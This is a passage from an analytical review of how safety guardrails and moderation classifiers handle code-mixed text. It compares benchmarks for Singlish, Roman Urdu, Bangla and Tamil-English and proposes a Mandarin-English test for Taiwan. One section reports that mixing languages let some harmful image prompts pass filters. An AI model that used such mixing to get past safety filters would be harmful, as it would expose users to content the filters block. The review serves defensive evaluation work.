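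| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |

The scores in the table look better than they are, because all of them are lower than a guardrail would get by flagging every item. Since 76.6 percent of the items are harmful, that guardrail would have perfect recall, a precision of 76.6 percent and an F1 of about 86.7.

The paper does not list recall, but F1 limits what it can be:

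recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1)

In strict mode, Qwen3Guard missed between 18 and 35 percent of the harmful Singlish items in RabakBench, assuming its precision was between 0.766 (no better than flagging at random) and 1. In the same mode, it missed only one of the 133 harmful messages in the TWGuard test. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two tests selected their messages. For the TWGuard test, Chu and colleagues kept harmful messages that existing tools had already scored as suspicious, while RabakBench includes items chosen because existing guardrails got them wrong.

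A guardrail's performance in a language depends heavily on the languages in its training data. WildGuard, which was trained mainly on English, performs fairly well on Singlish, probably because most Singlish words are English, but it detects almost no harmful text in Tamil. Chua and colleagues contrast its average score of 86 on English benchmarks with its average of 47 on RabakBench. The Tamil score lowers the RabakBench average, and on Singlish alone WildGuard scores only about 7 points below its English average.

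Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, the two strongest guardrails overall, score 3 and 5 points higher on the Chinese translations than on the Singlish originals. This may be because a translator has to replace local words like *atas* with ordinary Chinese ones, which makes the meaning easier to recognise.

Llama Guard 4 did best on Tamil, a language that Meta doesn't list as supported. Better comprehension of Tamil is unlikely to explain this, because Tamil speakers rated the machine translations into Tamil 2.5 out of 5 on average, while the Chinese translations averaged 3.8. Llama Guard 4 may flag unfamiliar text more often, which raises F1 when three quarters of the items are harmful.

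Some low scores have little to do with language. On Singlish insults, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 1.3, compared with 57.7 on discriminatory remarks. Its policy has no category for insults, and the closest match the team found was defamation. gpt-oss-safeguard, which used RabakBench's own categories as its policy, scored 68.0 on insults.

The labels are also questionable. Chua and colleagues criticise guardrails for treating a Singlish exaggeration about jumping onto train tracks as a sign of self-harm, when local people hear only frustration. But in their instructions to the labelling models, they use a very similar remark as an example of suicidal thoughts. A guardrail that correctly treated such a remark as frustration could therefore be marked wrong.

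An early version of another benchmark, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), points out that RabakBench also consists largely of remarks that people made to each other. The full version of *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) has 21,640 samples in eight languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the samples, and guardrails did worse on them than on English text. But the benchmark compares whole languages, so it can't separate the effect of mixing from that of an unfamiliar language.

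### The same message in English and Urdu

To measure the effect of mixing, researchers have to keep the meaning the same and change only the form. Jamil and Rafi (2026), in *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, do this with Roman Urdu (Urdu written in Latin letters). They prepared 400 messages in three versions: English, Roman Urdu with some English words, and Roman Urdu with none. The messages cover indirect suicidal thoughts, psychological distress, threats, and coercion or manipulation, with 100 in each category. Three bilingual speakers checked the wording.

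Seven general-purpose language models then classified each message as containing a safety risk or not. They are not guardrail classifiers, but the task is much the same. The table shows their recall in percent.

| Model | All: English | All: mixed | All: Urdu | Suicidal thoughts: English | Suicidal thoughts: mixed | Suicidal thoughts: Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49 | 45 | 46 | 95 | 78 | 86 |
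| GPT-4o | 53 | 47 | 57 | 96 | 81 | 91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 72 | 76 | 80 | 96 | 89 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65 | 52 | 48 | 96 | 62 | 79 |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 72 | 66 | 73 | 97 | 69 | 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 17 | 17 | 81 | 30 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 | 43 | 91 | 59 | 77 |

Jamil and Rafi conclude that recall falls consistently in Roman Urdu, but in their figures GPT-4o mini did better in both Urdu versions than in English. Most of the average loss comes from the suicidal thoughts category, where average recall across the seven models fell from 93 percent in English to 67 percent in the mixed version and 81 percent in unmixed Urdu. For the other three categories together, average recall was 44 percent in English, 43 percent in the mixed version and 42 percent in unmixed Urdu.

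The low English figure suggests that many messages in those three categories aren't clearly harmful. In one published example, the writer only mentions a person who treats disagreement as needless drama. The test also has no harmless messages, so a model that flagged every message as risky would have scored 100 percent.

The large loss on suicidal thoughts is more convincing, because the models detected these messages reliably in English. The messages are indirect, so the result fits the prediction that mixing languages hides implied harm more than explicit harm. But the test includes no direct statements of suicidal thoughts for comparison.

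All seven models also did worse on the mixed versions in this category than on unmixed Urdu. This is surprising because English nouns in Chinese text helped most of the models that Mohamed and colleagues tested. The wording may be partly responsible, since the mixed version in the published example rephrases the sentence as well as adding English words. Both Urdu versions use Latin letters, so the test can't show how much of the loss comes from the script.

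### Bangla in two scripts

Two studies of Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, help separate the effect of script from the effect of mixing languages. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,049 test prompts in three versions. One is in Bangla script, one has about 40 percent of its words replaced with English, Hindi or Urdu words, most often English, and one is Bangla in Latin letters. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that three guardrails missed and, in brackets, the percentage of safe prompts they flagged. IndicGuard is a classifier for ten languages of India.

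| Guardrail | Bangla script | Mixed | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57.3 (1.0) | 60.1 (1.0) | 51.8 (19.8) |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 32.7 (2.3) | 35.2 (2.4) | 60.4 (5.6) |
| IndicGuard 4B | 30.3 (10.6) | 32.3 (9.9) | 62.9 (4.7) |

Mixing languages added only 2 to 3 points to the miss rates. Writing Bangla in Latin letters added 28 points for PolyGuard and 33 for IndicGuard. Llama Guard 3 missed fewer harmful prompts in Latin letters, but it also flagged a fifth of the safe ones.

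Kabir and colleagues also trained their own small classifier. After training only on Bangla script, it had an average F1 of 87.2 across four levels of severity. Its F1 fell to 76.3 on mixed prompts and 39.4 on prompts in Latin letters. Training on all three forms raised the mixed score to 88.3 and the Latin-letter score to 84.4. The mixed examples helped much more than in Mazumder and Anil's Hindi-English experiment, where they raised F1 by only 0.03.

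This test is easier than real moderation in one respect. Of its 698 safe prompts, 576 are customer complaints that follow a few templates, so a classifier trained on similar complaints could recognise them by their phrasing. The mixed sentences are also cruder than natural ones, because the software swapped individual words, ignoring grammar.

*BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) distinguishes six forms of Bangla: standard Bangla, Bangla in Latin letters, "Banglish" (Latin letters with English nouns), Bangla script with English nouns, misspelled Bangla and regional dialect. Its test has 354 prompts and compares the paper's own guardrail with two others.

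| Guardrail | Harmful prompts flagged | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 55.2% | 13.3% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 41.7% | 35.6% |
| BanglaVeilGuard | 88.5% | 20.0% |

The full test has 204 harmful prompts, but no whole number of prompts out of 204 gives 88.5 or 55.2 percent. The figures fit 96 harmful and 90 safe prompts, so they probably come from a smaller subset. Hassan and Hossain don't break the results down by form.

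One test put a guardrail in front of TigerLLM, a small Bangla chatbot. The chatbot answered 3 of 41 harmful prompts in standard Bangla (7 percent) and 3 of 23 in Bangla script with English nouns (13 percent). The confidence intervals for these rates overlap widely, so the test can't show whether mixing languages made any difference.

Refusal rates for harmless prompts varied more. The guarded chatbot refused 33 percent of them in standard Bangla, 35 percent with English nouns and 61 percent in dialect. Hassan and Hossain attribute the dialect result to the guardrail's uncertainty about regional forms. But they took the dialect prompts from a hate-speech dataset, while the other prompts are variants of the same standard sentences, so the harmless dialect prompts may have touched on more sensitive subjects.

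A study outside safety research also suggests that mixing languages matters less than how well a model handles the language. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) measures how often models' answers are faithful to the information supplied. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 86.4 percent in English, 24.2 percent in Hindi and 24.4 percent in mixed Hindi-English.

### Real prompts and their translations

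The Bangla researchers created mixed sentences from unmixed ones. *Going PLACES* did the reverse, using prompts that students in Ghana, Nigeria and India wrote for image generators. Its researchers translated the non-English words in the mixed prompts with Google Translate and ran the original and translated versions through two filters.

| Prompts flagged | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
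| In both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |
| Only in English | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Only in the mixed version | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| In neither version | 92.97% | 74.10% |

The paper treats prompts flagged only in English as evidence that mixing gets past filters. Of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged in English, 39 percent passed in mixed form, but 32 percent of those it flagged in mixed form passed in English. With Perspective API, the changes in the two directions almost cancel out. Mixing makes the filters less consistent but reduced the total number of flags only slightly.

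One filter flagged a harmless request for a picture of a man holding *igiya* but allowed the translated version, which used "rope" instead. The unfamiliar word may have triggered the false alarm.

It is unclear whether the other changes were errors, because nobody labelled the prompts' wording as harmful or safe. The students submitted the prompts because the resulting images were harmful, and the organisers had encouraged prompts that looked innocent. A text filter that passed such a prompt may therefore have classified the text correctly.

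The comparison also can't reveal harmful text that a filter misses in both versions. A translation program might well turn 「他們那種人就是 low」 into "people like that are just low". If the filter didn't recognize the Taiwanese sense of "low", it could pass both versions, and this would count as agreement.

Translation can also distort the comparison in other ways. According to *SEA-Guard* (2026), a study of a classifier for Southeast Asia, machine translation performs poorly for many of the region's languages, and translated datasets often leave out sensitive local subjects. Chua and colleagues note that translation models tend to soften toxic text or misunderstand local slang. If a translation softens an insult, a filter may pass both the original and the English version, and the comparison won't show that it missed the original.

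Automatic measures of translation quality can mislead. RabakBench automatically compared the meaning of each translation with its original. GPT-4o mini's Chinese translations scored 69.5 and those approved by language professionals scored 66.6, but human raters slightly preferred the approved translations. The automatic measure may reward literal translation, which is often the wrong choice for slang.

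### When unfamiliar text goes to a reviewer

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues found that the system allowed a smaller share of hateful posts when the posts mixed Tamil and English. They also tested the same 3,017 posts entirely in Tamil.

| | English | Tamil-English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| All posts sent to reviewers | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |

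The system allowed only posts with very low hate scores, so even slight uncertainty sent a post to a reviewer. Of the hateful posts it had allowed in English, it sent 79 percent to reviewers and flagged 12 percent when they were in mixed form. The three guardrails that Kabir and colleagues tested on Bangla could only label a prompt safe or unsafe, with no option to send uncertain cases to a reviewer.

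Fewer misses therefore don't mean that the detector interpreted the mixed posts correctly. It was trained only on English examples of hate, and it sent nearly two thirds of the Tamil posts to reviewers. An operator would need about twice as many reviews for mixed posts as for English ones, and people who code-switch would wait longer for their messages to appear.

Results also depend on the detector. MetaHateBERT, another hate-speech model with thresholds set by the same procedure, flagged 2.9 percent of harmless posts in English and 43.6 percent in the mixed form.

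### What carries over to Mandarin and English

Mandarin-English sentences in Taiwan most resemble the mixed Bangla prompts, because each language keeps its usual script. Guardrails lost only 2 to 3 points on those prompts. The loss from mixing alone may be even smaller for Mandarin and English, which are both well covered in training. For example, together they make up almost half of Qwen3Guard's data.

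The much larger losses in Roman Urdu and Latin-letter Bangla are a poor guide to ordinary English insertions in Taiwan. They may be more relevant to phonetic spellings such as 花黑噴 ("what happen"), but Taiwanese writers usually respell only a word or phrase, so a classifier can still process the rest of the sentence. An improvised spelling should reduce detection most when the respelled word is the insult.

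The Bangla result also doesn't address the difficulty with the local sense of "low", because Kabir and colleagues replaced words with translations meant to keep the same meaning. The Singlish results are more relevant to this problem, but they don't separate the effect of unfamiliar meanings from the effects of policy differences or of how the team selected its items.

Other evidence about local meaning comes from 108 of the Bangla prompts, which people wrote from Bangladeshi court records and news reports instead of translating an English dataset. Six language models correctly labelled only 9 percent of these prompts when they were in Bangla script. That figure exaggerates the difficulty, because 88 of the 108 have the highest severity label, which the models seldom used for any prompt.

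The models' replies are a better guide. The models responded appropriately to 54 percent of the locally written prompts in Bangla script, compared with 68 to 83 percent of the prompts from other sources. The figure for the local prompts was also 54 percent in the mixed versions and 53 percent in Latin letters, so the form made almost no difference. The content was harder, probably because it required local knowledge. Better coverage of Mandarin and English would not necessarily solve a similar problem in Taiwan.

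None of these tests measures the effect of a marked switch. Software that replaces words at random can't reproduce a writer's decision to use English where readers expect Mandarin, as in the sarcastic 「他們的中文 very good 喔」 ("their Chinese is *very good*, isn't it"). The forum comments in RabakBench probably include some deliberate switches, but nobody labelled which ones local readers would find unexpected.

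A matched test for Taiwan would have to start from real mixed messages. Taiwanese writers, rather than a translation program, could then rewrite them entirely in Mandarin, keeping the meaning and tone as close as possible. To detect a loss as small as the one in Bangla, researchers would need roughly 1,250 pairs of harmful messages, assuming that the classifier labeled the two versions differently in a tenth of the pairs. About 60 pairs would be enough to detect a 20-point loss, even if the labels differed in three-tenths of them.

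## Catching mixed harm without blocking ordinary mixed speech

A classifier that flagged every Chinese message containing Latin letters would catch 「他們那種人就是 low」 ("people like that are just low"). It would also block people who write "OK", name a brand or mention a "paper" due for a course. Developers therefore have to judge any fix for missed harm by its false alarms as well.

### What false alarms cost

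Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 27 safety benchmarks in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Journal of Online Trust and Safety) and found that only five systematically measured false alarms. In one of the five, Yoo, Yang and Lee tested filters that block text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filters blocked 97.9 percent of harmless queries that mixed languages. Those queries probably mixed more languages than a typical Taiwanese post, but the result shows that unusual form is a poor sign of harm.

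Classifiers trained on examples of harm do much better, though they can still treat a harmless sentence differently when it mixes languages. The detector that Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tested allowed the English sentence "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" but flagged its Tamil-English version. Among harmless posts that it allowed in English, it sent 34 percent of the mixed-language versions to human reviewers and flagged another 1.5 percent.

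Small error rates add up for people who write a lot. Suppose someone sends 20 harmless messages a day and the errors are independent. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, the chance that at least one message is blocked each day is 18 percent. With a false positive rate of 3 percent, that chance rises to 46 percent.

People could avoid these blocks by writing only standard Mandarin, but among friends who normally mix languages, that would stand out and could sound cold.

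### Local training data

Training on local text is the most direct way to teach a classifier expected words such as "low". *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that Singapore's government uses to screen text in its own AI services.

LionGuard 2 uses an OpenAI model to convert each message into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. A small classifier, the only part the team trained, takes these numbers as input. It has one output for safe or unsafe and others for six categories of harm, four of which have two levels of severity. For hateful text, the lower level is discriminatory remarks and the higher is hate speech, so an operator could respond to the sentence containing the word "low" with a warning instead of blocking it.

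The training set has 26,207 texts, about 20,000 of them comments from Singaporean forums. Three language models labelled all the texts, and the team chose the models the same way as for RabakBench, the Singaporean safety test.

The classifier averaged an F1 of 80.3 when trained on the Singaporean comments alone, 45.3 when trained on public English datasets alone, and 81.5 when trained on both. When Tan and colleagues added machine translations in Malay and Tamil to the Singlish training data, F1 on Tamil text fell from 50.9 to 23.1. They suspect that their translation model lost the toxicity of the comments or misunderstood their context. Translated examples had worked well for Japanese, but those came from an English safety dataset, not forum slang.

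On RabakBench, LionGuard 2 had F1 scores of 88.1 on Singlish and 87.8 on Chinese, although its training data contained Chinese only inside Singlish comments. These scores are less impressive than they look, because flagging every item in the later version of RabakBench would score almost as high. On the team's own test, which is more informative, LionGuard 2 scored 77.0 and the best of seven other systems scored 57.1, though LionGuard 2 had trained on the same kinds of text. F1 combines misses and false alarms, so these scores don't measure how much harmless Singlish the classifier blocks.

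The small classifier needs little computing power to run and update. It took 60 seconds to train on an ordinary processor, so a team could retrain it whenever new slang appears. A version of Llama Guard 3 that the team fine-tuned on Singlish did slightly better on RabakBench, but took 16 hours to train on a data-centre chip. With the small classifier, though, every message has to pass through OpenAI's model, and a change to that model could force the team to retrain. The team also keeps most of its training data private to protect users and respect copyright, which limits what other developers can reuse.

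The TWGuard experiments in Taiwan showed that training on about a thousand local messages can remove most of a classifier's misses. Local data should help most with expressions that are common in the community but rare in standard training sets. It should help less with 「他們的中文 very good 喔」 ("their Chinese is *very good*, isn't it"), because a classifier trained on single messages isn't given the rest of the thread.

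### Generating mixed sentences

Harmful mixed messages are scarce, so developers may want to generate more. Mazumder and Anil describe early generators that take a sentence and its translation, then use a grammatical theory, such as the Matrix Language Frame or the equivalence constraint, to determine where the language can switch.

A generator of this kind might start from 「他們那種人就是低級」 and "people like that are just vulgar". With Mandarin as the matrix language, it could replace any content word with its English counterpart, producing 「他們那種人就是 vulgar」 or 「他們那種 people 就是低級」. Both fit the Mandarin frame, but a Taiwanese forum user would find them odd, because people there say "low" and have no reason to put "people" in English. Grammar determines where an English word can go, but which word people use, and in front of whom, depends on the community.

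In one study that Mazumder and Anil cite, training on rule-generated sentences improved a model's word predictions on real mixed text about as much as doubling the amount of real mixed text did. This gain was in word prediction rather than harm detection. For harm detection, the best result is Kabir and colleagues' gain on mixed Bangla prompts, but their test sentences came from the same kind of word replacement as their training sentences. Mazumder and Anil found no controlled study of whether more natural synthetic text leads to better classifiers.

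Language models can now write mixed sentences without explicit grammar rules. *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs* (2025) cites an analysis that found such text largely followed human patterns, except that it often repeated a word in both languages. In *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens* (2025), however, human raters found that generated Mandarin-English text did not yet match spontaneous bilingual speech, and a language model used as a judge overrated it. A developer who relied on such a judge could approve sentences that people in Taiwan would not write.

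*ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that, in English, language models and back-translation tend to tidy the grammar of toxic sentences and weaken their meaning. A generator meant to produce insults could therefore produce a polite complaint that is still labelled "harmful", and a classifier trained on it would learn to flag complaints.

Gupta and colleagues recommend generating a large pool of examples and training only on the best ones, since a small filtered set can give better results than the whole pool. Two of the filters they list would need changing for a guardrail. One removes toxic text, which the harmful half of the training set needs. The other removes text to which a language model assigns low probability, and could discard most marked switches.

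Starting from real local messages avoids some of these problems. The LionGuard team had a language model rewrite forum comments as chatbot requests, told it to keep the tone and local terms, and used 2,098 of the results. A Taiwanese team could do the same with insults that contain "low", and add harmless messages such as 「手機電量很 low」 ("my phone battery is really low") so that the classifier doesn't learn to flag the word itself. Native speakers would still have to check the output, which would take up some of the time saved by generating it.

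### Translating before classifying

A guardrail can also translate each message into English and classify the translation. In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built such a system for 132 languages. One module identifies the language, a second translates the text, and a third writes a short assessment followed by a label. They tested it on 500 English texts generated by a language model with its safety training removed, and on machine translations of the same texts.

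| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts missed | 4% | 35% |
| Safe texts flagged | 1% | 23% |

Upadhayay and Behzadan trace X-Guard's lowest scores to failed translations and warn that it handles slang and culturally specific harm poorly. X-Guard may do better on Chinese than its average across languages, because Chinese was among the about 50 languages its translation model already covered. But French was also among them, and X-Guard's accuracy in French was 70 percent, compared with 87 percent for Llama Guard 3. Their test of mixed input combines whole questions in several languages, none of them Chinese, so it doesn't measure how X-Guard handles an English word inside a Mandarin sentence.

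Better translation helps detect harmful text. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compared the best translation-based system for each language with the best classifier that reads the original. The translation-based system did better in 13 of 16 languages when the classifier had not trained on the kind of text in the test, but in only 3 of 7 when it had. The gains from translation were larger for languages with more text online. The study did not include Chinese, but its results suggest that translation could be a useful stopgap for a service in Taiwan with no local training data, and that a classifier trained on local posts would often be better.

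Translation should help with inserted words whose local meaning the translation model can handle, but it removes the switch between languages. *A Survey of Code-switching* (2023) lists quoting someone as a common purpose of switching. In the invented sentence 「他又在那邊 I studied abroad」 ("there he goes again with his 'I studied abroad'"), the switch to English marks where the mocking quotation begins. A translation program could turn this into "he was studying abroad there again", which loses the mockery.

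Operators could classify both a message and its translation, and send the message to a reviewer when the results differ. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tested this on their Tamil-English posts. They compared it with a simpler rule that sends a post to a reviewer whenever the detector's confidence is low.

| Rule for mixed posts | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged | All posts reviewed |
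|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Review when confidence is low | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Review when the two versions differ | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |

Comparing two versions of each post cut both kinds of error by more than half but required about six more reviews per hundred posts. However, the second version was the original English post, not a translation of the mixed one. A real system would have to translate the mixed post itself, which would introduce errors. It would also miss the sarcastic "very good" whenever the detector classified both versions as compliments.

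### Trusting each tool where it works

Many moderation systems combine tools, such as an English toxicity classifier and a list of offensive words. Each may be reliable for one kind of message and misleading for another. *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (Chebolu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Indian social media text, mostly in a mixture of Hindi and English. The study used Detoxify (an English toxicity classifier), a classifier for Indian languages, and a set of rules for threats and extreme slurs.

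| Tool | English profanity caught | Slurs in romanised Hindi caught | Violent threats caught | Harmless slang and quotations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 98.5% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 62.8% |
| Indian-language classifier | 48.8% | 12.6% | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| Rules | 5.6% | 54.4% | 100% | 5.5% |

Detoxify catches nearly all the English swearing but almost none of the Hindi slurs, and it flags most of the harmless slang. The rules may have scored perfectly on threats because the researchers used similar patterns to identify them.

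Their system, ToxGate, learns how much weight to give each tool for each message. It represents the message as a list of numbers, converts each tool's output into another list, and combines them:

combined representation = message + sum of (gate × tool output)

Each gate lies between 0 and 1 and depends on both the message and the tool's output. If a Taiwanese word list contributed 1 whenever "low" appeared, a gate of 0.9 near words for people would reduce that contribution to 0.9 in the insult, and a gate of 0.1 near words for batteries would reduce it to 0.1 in the remark about a phone.

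Averaged over three datasets and four underlying models, ToxGate raised F1 only from 0.909 to 0.913. When Chebolu and colleagues trained it on one Hindi-English dataset and tested it on another, F1 rose more, from 0.565 to 0.632. One of the eight combinations they tried accounted for more than half of that improvement, and without it the average gain would be about 0.035. ToxGate helped most with explicit slurs, where F1 rose from 0.680 to 0.739. On romanised Hindi it did no better than the plain model, probably because none of the three tools was strong there.

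Chebolu and colleagues found that ToxGate still missed abuse that was implicit or depended on social context. A Taiwanese version would face the same limit, since weighting only helps when the underlying tools already detect something. It would suit explicit insults in Hokkien or English if each language had a good detection tool.

### Supplying the setting

To judge those messages, a classifier may need to know where they appeared, who would read them and what came before. Zhou and colleagues found that a description of the setting helped models, but every label in their test depended on the setting. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that the preceding comment did not help classifiers they trained on ordinary Wikipedia comments.

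Some kinds of context intrude on privacy more than others. The name of a public board contains no personal information and could help a classifier recognise that regulars there tease each other with "low". The preceding message is more sensitive because someone else wrote it and may not expect a guardrail supplier to receive it. To judge whether two people are friends, an operator would have to keep records of who talks to whom. Guessing a reader's age or ethnicity would be even more intrusive, and a wrong guess could lead the system to treat people unfairly.

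A classifier may need very little context to interpret marked switches. *Beyond Bilingual* describes how speakers follow their partner's choice of language or depart from it to manage social distance. An operator could record only the language of the preceding message and pass that label to the classifier. The classifier could then distinguish "Do you understand?" after an English question from the same words after an immigrant's message in Mandarin. The second case would warrant another look, though the label wouldn't prove condescension, since the writer might be more comfortable in English.

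A chatbot's operator already has the earlier turns of a conversation, but sending them to a guardrail run by another company exposes more text to that company. If each check included the previous ten messages, the guardrail would process about eleven times as much text, making it slower and more expensive.

### Who should label the messages

Annotators decide what a classifier learns and what counts as an error in a test. When harm depends on which language people expect, annotators need to know what people expect. Someone from Beijing can read every character of a PTT post and still not know whether the English word "low" is unusual on PTT.

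A panel of Taiwanese people may still be too narrow. Native speakers wrote AraSafe, an Arabic safety benchmark, but Mustafa and Wu point out that about two thirds of its contributors came from Egypt. A panel of Taipei students could be skewed in a similar way. Listeners in Lin's experiment judged Mandarin-English speech differently depending on whether they were bilingual or bicultural, so a panel should also include people with different experience of English.

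Regular users of a board can best judge whether a language switch is ordinary there, but they may overlook harm if they have grown used to jokes about a group that few of them belong to. People from the targeted group should therefore help decide whether a message is demeaning, even if they never use the board. When they disagree with the regular users, researchers should record both labels instead of averaging them, because the operator has to decide in its rules whose judgement counts.

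Careful labelling can matter more than how much data a language has. Mustafa and Wu describe a hate-speech competition that included English and Bodo, a language of north-eastern India with few digital resources. The best system scored an F1 of 0.85 on Bodo and 0.81 on English. The organisers attribute the higher Bodo score partly to its labels, on which annotators agreed much more closely than on the English ones.

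### A test of the Mandarin-English effect

Mustafa and Wu scored existing benchmarks on nine qualities, and coverage of mixed language was the weakest. They gave 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks no points for dialect and code-switching, though the exact count is uncertain because their two raters agreed only slightly on this quality before they tightened the definitions. They recommend that benchmarks include text by native writers, use categories of harm based on the local context, report false alarms and mixed-language results separately, and test under conditions close to real use. They drew these recommendations from patterns in the benchmarks and do not claim to have shown that following them improves moderation.

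A Taiwanese test could apply them by having native writers produce each item in Mandarin, in English and in mixed form, and write safe items to accompany the harmful ones. Each item would include the board's name and the message it replies to. The table shows some invented examples.

| Item | Mandarin | English | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, expected switch | 他們那種人就是低級 | People like that are just trashy | 他們那種人就是 low |
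| Safe, expected switch | 我今天穿得很俗 | I'm dressed so tackily today | 我今天穿得很 low |
| Harmful, unexpected switch | 他們的中文好棒棒喔 | Oh, their Chinese is just *wonderful* | 他們的中文 very good 喔 |
| Safe, unexpected switch | 你的中文進步很多,很好! | Your Chinese has improved a lot, very good! | 你的中文進步很多,very good! |

The third row shows the main difficulty. Replacing "very good" with 很好 could remove the sarcasm, so the Mandarin version uses 好棒棒, childish praise that Taiwanese people often use sarcastically. A second group of native speakers would have to confirm that all three versions are equally harmful and equally explicit, and discard items that fail. Writers could start a third of the items in each form and adapt them into the other two, so that the same form isn't always the most natural.

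Suppose the test includes 300 harmful items and a classifier gives these results for the Mandarin and mixed versions.

| | Mixed version caught | Mixed version missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandarin version caught** | 180 | 45 |
| **Mandarin version missed** | 15 | 60 |

The classifier catches 225 of the Mandarin versions and 195 of the mixed ones, so recall falls from 75 to 65 percent. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference. It uses only the pairs with different results, because the other 240 don't favour either form. If mixing had no effect, the 60 remaining pairs should divide about equally. With *b* pairs missed only when mixed and *c* missed only when unmixed:

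McNemar's statistic = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 15

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce a value of 15 or more only about once in 10,000 tests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the loss is about 5 to 15 points.

The average could hide a large difference between types of switch. *Modeling Topics and Sociolinguistic Variation in Code-Switched Discourse* (2025) combines labels for topic and communicative purpose to study why bilingual speakers switch, and the Taiwanese test could follow a similar approach. Regular users of the board would first label each switch as expected or unexpected there. The same 300 pairs might then divide as follows.

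| Type of switch | Pairs | Missed only when mixed | Missed only in Mandarin | Loss of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 200 | 20 | 10 | 5 points |
| Unexpected | 100 | 25 | 5 | 20 points |

The loss is 15 points greater for unexpected switches, with a confidence interval from about 4 to 26 points. This would support the markedness model's prediction if expected and unexpected switches were equally rare in the training data. If a classifier catches the English version of an insult but misses both the Mandarin and mixed versions, the misses are more likely due to its weakness in Chinese than to the mixing.

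The safe items need the same analysis. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues applied McNemar's test to their Tamil-English pairs and found that mixing came with a significant fall in missed hate and a significant rise in false alarms. If they had tested only harmful items, mixing would have looked like an advantage.

Adding 300 safe items would bring the writers' total to 1,800 short texts. RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark in Mustafa and Wu's review, paid professionals between 19 and 54 US dollars an hour to adapt text into other languages. If a writer could finish four items an hour, each in all three forms, the writing would cost roughly 2,900 to 8,100 dollars at those rates, not including checking and labelling.
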